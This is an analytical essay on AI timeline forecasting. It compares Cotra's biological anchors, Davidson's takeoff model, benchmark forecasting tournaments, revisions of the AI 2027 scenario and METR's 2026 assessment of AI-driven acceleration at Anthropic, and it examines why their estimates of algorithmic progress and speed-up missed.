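After 2025, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and compute per dollar by 1.32, so physical compute grows by 1.87. Algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the compute requirement distribution that lies below that year's effective compute.

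### Davidson's extension

Cotra's model left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this in 2023. In his model, AI that automates more tasks attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which leads to better AI.

The Open Philanthropy report on the model starts from AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform all of them would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 2.4 times a year, that increase would take more than ten years. The median in the simulation, which includes rising investment and AI-assisted research, is three years.

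The extension moved the median date from about 2053 to 2043 but kept almost the same rate of algorithmic progress. In it, research inputs grew by about 18% a year and each doubling of inputs produced 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.18^1.25 ≈ 1.23 a year before AI began to help.

### Crox's check

In *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), John Crox put Epoch AI's newer estimates into Davidson's model and found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. Alexander used the same work to judge Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). *What Happened With Bio Anchors* gives later estimates of 3.6-fold a year for physical compute and 3-fold for algorithms, though other researchers now put the rate for algorithms higher.

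Alexander judged both forecasters fairly close on spending and hardware prices. Cotra forecast spending of $1 billion for 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, released that year, cost $400 million. Neither forecaster allowed for longer training runs, which let developers get more computation from the same chips. The largest error was in algorithmic progress.

Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold, but 3.6 is the later estimate for physical compute alone. Their own assumptions give growth of about 2.4-fold or 2.5-fold.

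Crox also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Crox based the new figure on a judgment that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's estimate of the distance from there to 100%. The table shows when the model then predicts full automation of the economy.

| Requirement | Davidson's growth rates | Epoch AI's growth rates |
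|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | 2040 | late 2034 |
| 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 | late 2028 |

Alexander attributes a revised date of 2030 to Epoch AI's numbers, but the new growth rates alone move the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from the lower requirement, which Crox calls the more debatable change. The 2.5% figure is a judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

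### Changing one driver at a time

Alexander describes the distance between the AI of 2020 and transformative AI as about twelve powers of ten of effective compute. At a constant growth rate, the time needed to cover it is

years = 12 / log10(yearly growth factor)

The table starts in 2020 and changes physical compute and algorithms separately.

| Rates used | Compute growth | Algorithmic growth | Years | Date |
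|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 1.87 | 1.3 | 31 | 2051 |
| Later estimate for algorithms only | 1.87 | 3 | 16 | 2036 |
| Later estimate for compute only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 18 | 2038 |
| Later estimates for both | 3.6 | 3 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithms moves the date most, but only by about two years more than correcting compute. Modest errors in spending and prices, together with the omitted length of training runs, almost halved the forecast growth of physical compute. Making both corrections brings the date forward by 19 years. This is less than the 28-year sum of their separate effects, because once one correction has brought the date closer, the other moves it less.

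Constant rates somewhat misrepresent Cotra's forecast, in which spending rose steeply before 2025. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that Cotra predicted the size of the largest 2025 model almost exactly. If so, nearly all the error up to 2025 came from algorithms. Over those five years, the forecast's algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year compounds to 3.7, while the later estimate of 3 times a year compounds to 243, so the forecast underestimated effective compute about 65-fold. The difference in compute growth matters mainly after 2025, when the later figure is itself an extrapolation.

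### Why the estimate was 1.3

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image classifiers. They retrained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year. An older review of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

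Cotra then chose a slower rate, because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra said readers might reasonably adjust the rate in either direction.

Using the image-classifier rate unchanged would have moved the date in the table from 2051 to 2044, and even the fastest halving time, 13 months, would have moved it only to 2042. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and that efficiency improves much faster on harder tasks. That evidence came later, so a forecaster in 2020 would have had to go well beyond the published estimates to reach a rate of 3.

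### A misplaced centre

The forecast gave an almost 10% chance that transformative AI would become affordable before 2031. If it becomes affordable in 2032, that date will be just above the forecast's 10th percentile and inside an 80% interval. The date is still unknown, but the errors in the forecast's growth rates show that its central estimate was too late.

Those errors also made the range of dates too wide. Suppose the requirement could be anywhere from six powers of ten below the central value to six above it. Cotra's growth rates then give dates from 2036 to 2067, while the later rates give 2026 to 2037. The requirement is equally uncertain in both cases, but faster growth crosses that range in fewer years.

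Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values instead of distributions for algorithmic progress and hardware prices. The criticism is sound, but a distribution based on the evidence of 2020 would not have helped much. Halving times of 13 to 36 months give dates from 2042 to 2052 in the example. This ten-year range is narrower than the 21 years between the forecast's own 10% and 50% dates, and it excludes 2036, the date given by the later estimate.

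In her sensitivity analysis, Cotra discussed which parameters mattered most and gave readers tools to try their own values. Alexander says the analysis served this purpose "at least in spirit", but it was not a global sensitivity analysis. A global analysis could have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress, provided the distribution for algorithmic progress was wide enough.

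Most of the research went into the compute requirement. Cotra wrote that, of the model's four main components, algorithmic progress was the one "I have spent the least time thinking about". Yet a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about eight years at Cotra's growth rates, the same as raising algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 1.75 times a year. Alexander adds that dropping every anchor except the brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected early on that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, but mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

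### Was the brain the wrong comparison?

The best defence of Cotra's report is that it disclosed its weakest input and let readers replace it. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors help to rule out very early or very late dates even if the median is unreliable. This argument works better for bounds on compute than for bounds on dates, because a wrong growth rate moves the date bounds as well. In the example above, changing the growth rate moves the late bound from 2067 to 2037.

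Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI rejected the comparison, arguing that evolution and computer engineering use computation so differently that the brain's consumption is a poor guide to what AI needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that much of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make.

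*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* again criticizes the forecast, arguing that averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but not if the method that produces them has no connection to the answer. Its main example is the evolution anchor, since over 90% of that anchor's computation comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and leave a plausible one in the middle. That keeps the extremes from distorting the median, but it isn't evidence that the middle anchor is right.

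The critics also point to reasoning models, which use more compute while answering. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this change too small to matter over twelve powers of ten, and argues that progress since 2020 has mostly followed effective compute, as Cotra expected.

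Another objection, from a reader of Astral Codex Ten, is that social pressure may have favoured a respectable date. The reader suggested that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have changed other inputs to keep the conclusion reasonable. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had so little evidence on algorithms to choose from. The reader replied that the model did leave room for judgement, since Cotra brought the median forward to about 2040 in 2022 through several other changes. Neither could establish what she would have done in 2020 with a faster rate.

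Even an accurate date would not settle whether the brain was a good guide to the compute required, because a different requirement can produce the same date. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept the structure of Cotra's model but replaced the biological requirement with a personal estimate, at one point about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That is roughly a million times the compute used to train GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020. At Cotra's original growth rates, developers would close that gap by about 2036, the same date as in the example that keeps the biological requirement and corrects only algorithmic progress.

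## Forecasts compared with the AI progress of 2025 and 2026

Analysts can quickly check forecasts of AI test scores, but they cannot yet check forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt hired professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard tests) over the next four years. The table compares their central forecasts for June 2022 with the outcomes.

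| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something V2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Two of the four outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four independent outcomes only about 5% of the time. MATH was by far the largest miss. The forecasters expected a score of about 52% in 2025, and AI systems almost reached it three years early.

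The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. In 2025 it scored the first questions to come due. The table shows the average probability each group gave to progress being at least as fast as it was.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
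| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, so by this measure only the superforecasters' forecast for the gold medal missed. But all eight probabilities are below 50%, so progress was faster than both groups expected on every question. The ranges were mostly wide enough but centred on progress that was too slow. Language models caused all four surprises, so the four questions amount to little more than one independent test. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues complained of this shortage of resolved forecasts.

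### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one detailed scenario rather than a range. In it, AI automates all coding at a leading American company and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. The scenario was somewhat faster than its authors' median forecasts.

The AI 2027 scenario contains many dated numbers, so readers can check it before the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of grouping related ones first, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

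The scenario's takeoff runs from the start of 2027, about 20 months after publication, to the end of that year, about 32 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 31 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75%.

Averaging hides large differences between the predictions. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while the revenue of leading developers was at 80%. A critic in that discussion objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. The reply was that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The figure for research is low partly because the AI Futures Project had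 lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when the scenario began.

Some of the political predictions also look wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and prioritized acquiring compute, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this in August.

### A model with many uncertain inputs

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model. It simulates a leading AI company in a loop:

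1. Human programmers and AI agents write code. The more capable the AI, the more of the coding it does.
2. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. *Research taste*, which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gains from each one. AI gradually takes over this work as well.
4. The results improve algorithms. Better algorithms, multiplied by training compute, raise effective compute, which makes the AI more capable at the first step.

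The model contains the feedback that compute-only forecasts leave out. It is a Monte Carlo model whose uncertain inputs include how much research taste improves as effective compute grows.

The first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The new model's forecast for this milestone was about three years later than its predecessor's, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before it could do all the coding.

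### Three revisions in 2026

The forecasts then moved earlier three times in a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their dates forward in April, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

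That second judgement exposed a weakness in the method, because nobody knows which time horizon amounts to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set the milestone. One extrapolates developers' revenue. The other, which they preferred, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

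In Kokotajlo's central estimates for the uplift method, uplift was 2 in August and an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The method projects exponential growth in uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) = 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, this would take 21 months and put the milestone in May 2028.

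The milestone's date is sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, as something like a lower bound, and in April Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 delays the milestone to about April 2030, and an uplift of 4 brings it forward to September 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found encouraging. The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the methods differ only in how they set the capability at which AI can do all the coding. They share the rest of the model, including the part that turns faster coding into faster progress.

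The table shows how the medians of two of the forecasters changed. The last row covers a harder milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
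| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's last revision was the largest. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. By November, the central date for the harder milestone was close to the early end of that interval. The interval spanned 43 years but did not prevent this surprise, because nearly all of its width was on the late side.

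Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction are only a weak sign that these forecasters could have predicted theirs, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated its dates on the assumption that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption may not hold. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea.

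### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision rested mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with its staff. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

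The data included several models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that these models affected the result, since Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of only 1.7 times.

The 95% interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to analyse the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is below the interval. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR judged overall that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, but that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising.

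METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, which rarely did research entirely on its own. METR saw no sign of a shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits had changed several times during the work.

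Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers. The full report given to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found the report left out too much. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, agreed the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Some critics doubt that METR can act as an independent check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR accepts no payment from developers, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly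 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

The assessment also covers only one company and only *well-specified tasks*, which have a clear goal and a result that is easy to check. METR thinks this focus could exaggerate the acceleration, as could an unusually slow start by Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. It also lists reasons the assessment could understate the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates were still rising.

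### An outcome with a probability below 4%

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to estimate how much AI alone had sped up progress. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and the paper attributed 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI, so AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the speed-up had been the part of the scenario furthest behind in the grading dispute.

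Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three. Zvi reports that METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

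Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong input values and mistakes in the model's structure, but could not reach a strong conclusion. One possible explanation is the estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The forecasters lowered that estimate when they replaced the *AI 2027* model, and METR's finding concerns the same period.

In the meantime, they kept the model and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because this meant the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most runs that matched only the November figure.

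This filtering relies on a model under the conditions where it has been tested least. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs would match, and those would mostly combine unusual values of several inputs. If the surprise came from a wrong equation, the matching runs would contain the same error and might reproduce the November figure for the wrong reason. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028, but most of them also relied on data from Anthropic.

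How badly the model failed depends on whether METR's estimate is right. If AI caused 80% of the increase, progress at 1.3 times the old rate would mean a speed-up of 1.24, which would be much less surprising, and progress at three times the old rate would mean a speed-up of 2.6. Even if the speed-up was exactly 1.7, one outcome can't show how well calibrated the model is.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

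METR's figure of 80% is the least certain part of its assessment. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out training compute as a cause but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. If such effects multiply, a doubling would leave a factor of about 1.5 to explain instead of 1.9.

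Staff survey results are hard to take at face value. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic employees reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Tadepalli had earlier shown that making researchers seven times as fast would be enough to raise overall progress by 1.6 times. But Tadepalli later calculated that, if a team's speed rises roughly with the square root of its size, making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people. Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models.

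OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff or compute they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of staff or 30% of compute. On the same assumptions, AI made researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. This comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

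OpenAI's progress also accelerated in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes the steeper fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Google DeepMind's recovery also suggests that AI assistance is not yet decisive. Its Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders in the autumn, although its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's.

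Anthropic's progress may also have accelerated because the company was catching up with competitors. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds this catch-up in the public record and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who conclude that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

These objections weaken the case for an imminent runaway process more than they weaken the finding that progress sped up. The AI Futures forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. That would require an AI that excels at AI research to master other fields quickly too. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence has no bearing on this step, and that a lack of data from those fields could delay it. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* takes a position in between, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher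 in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam's more basic criticism is that benchmark trends overstate what AI does in practice. The evidence is data OpenAI and Google have published on how often their AI succeeds at tasks from their own research. At Google, AI systems succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons inferred from benchmark scores are about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100.

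Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers take, and an expert who already knows the software can be up to ten times as fast. Even if this accounted for a full factor of ten, a gap of three to four times would remain.

Fast growth can also close a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings. At METR's current doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon on real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 21 months. Naam's more serious criticism is that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% time horizon on real work grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or the benchmark trend implied. That is a short period, though, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

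The gap also depends on which tasks the benchmark is compared with. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on typical internal tasks at AI companies is only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. On software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The forecaster had expected a factor of 4 for the easy-to-check tasks and calls this a clear error. Even without Naam's much larger gap, the time horizon of the same AI systems varies by a factor of 40 to 60 with the type of task.

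METR's estimate that progress has doubled applies only to well-specified tasks, and the data from OpenAI and Google suggest that messier work has improved less.

### What a compute-only range would have shown

Progress has sped up before without a matching change in compute. With the shift to reasoning models in 2024, growth in Epoch AI's capability index rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. At the time, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expected the faster pace to end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. That forecast may still prove right for the industry as a whole, but progress at Anthropic had sped up again by October 2026.

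Jared Kaplan of Anthropic writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

The compute-only scenarios in this report's opening example would have understated the speedup that METR measured. Effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year in the middle scenario and 15-fold in the fast one. If the capability index rises by the same number of points each time effective compute grows tenfold, as in the AI Futures Model, it rises log(15)/log(10.8) = 1.14 times as fast in the fast scenario as in the middle one. METR measured a ratio of 1.9, and even 1.3, the low figure that would not have surprised it, is above the scenarios' range.

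With algorithms improving threefold a year, compute would have to grow about 31-fold a year to reach 1.9. No forecaster would have included such a scenario, and METR found no acceleration in training compute. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where algorithmic progress follows compute, steady growth in compute would have produced steady growth in capability. If Tadepalli is right about the cause, a version that tracked experimental compute separately might have shown part of the acceleration.

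Adding a second driver would have helped only a little. When both compute and algorithms vary, the 90% interval in the earlier worked example extends to growth of 25 times a year, at which the index rises 1.35 times as fast. This interval includes METR's low figure but not its central estimate. The AI Futures Model had many more drivers and included the feedback from AI to AI research, but it still assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up of the size that METR's figures imply.
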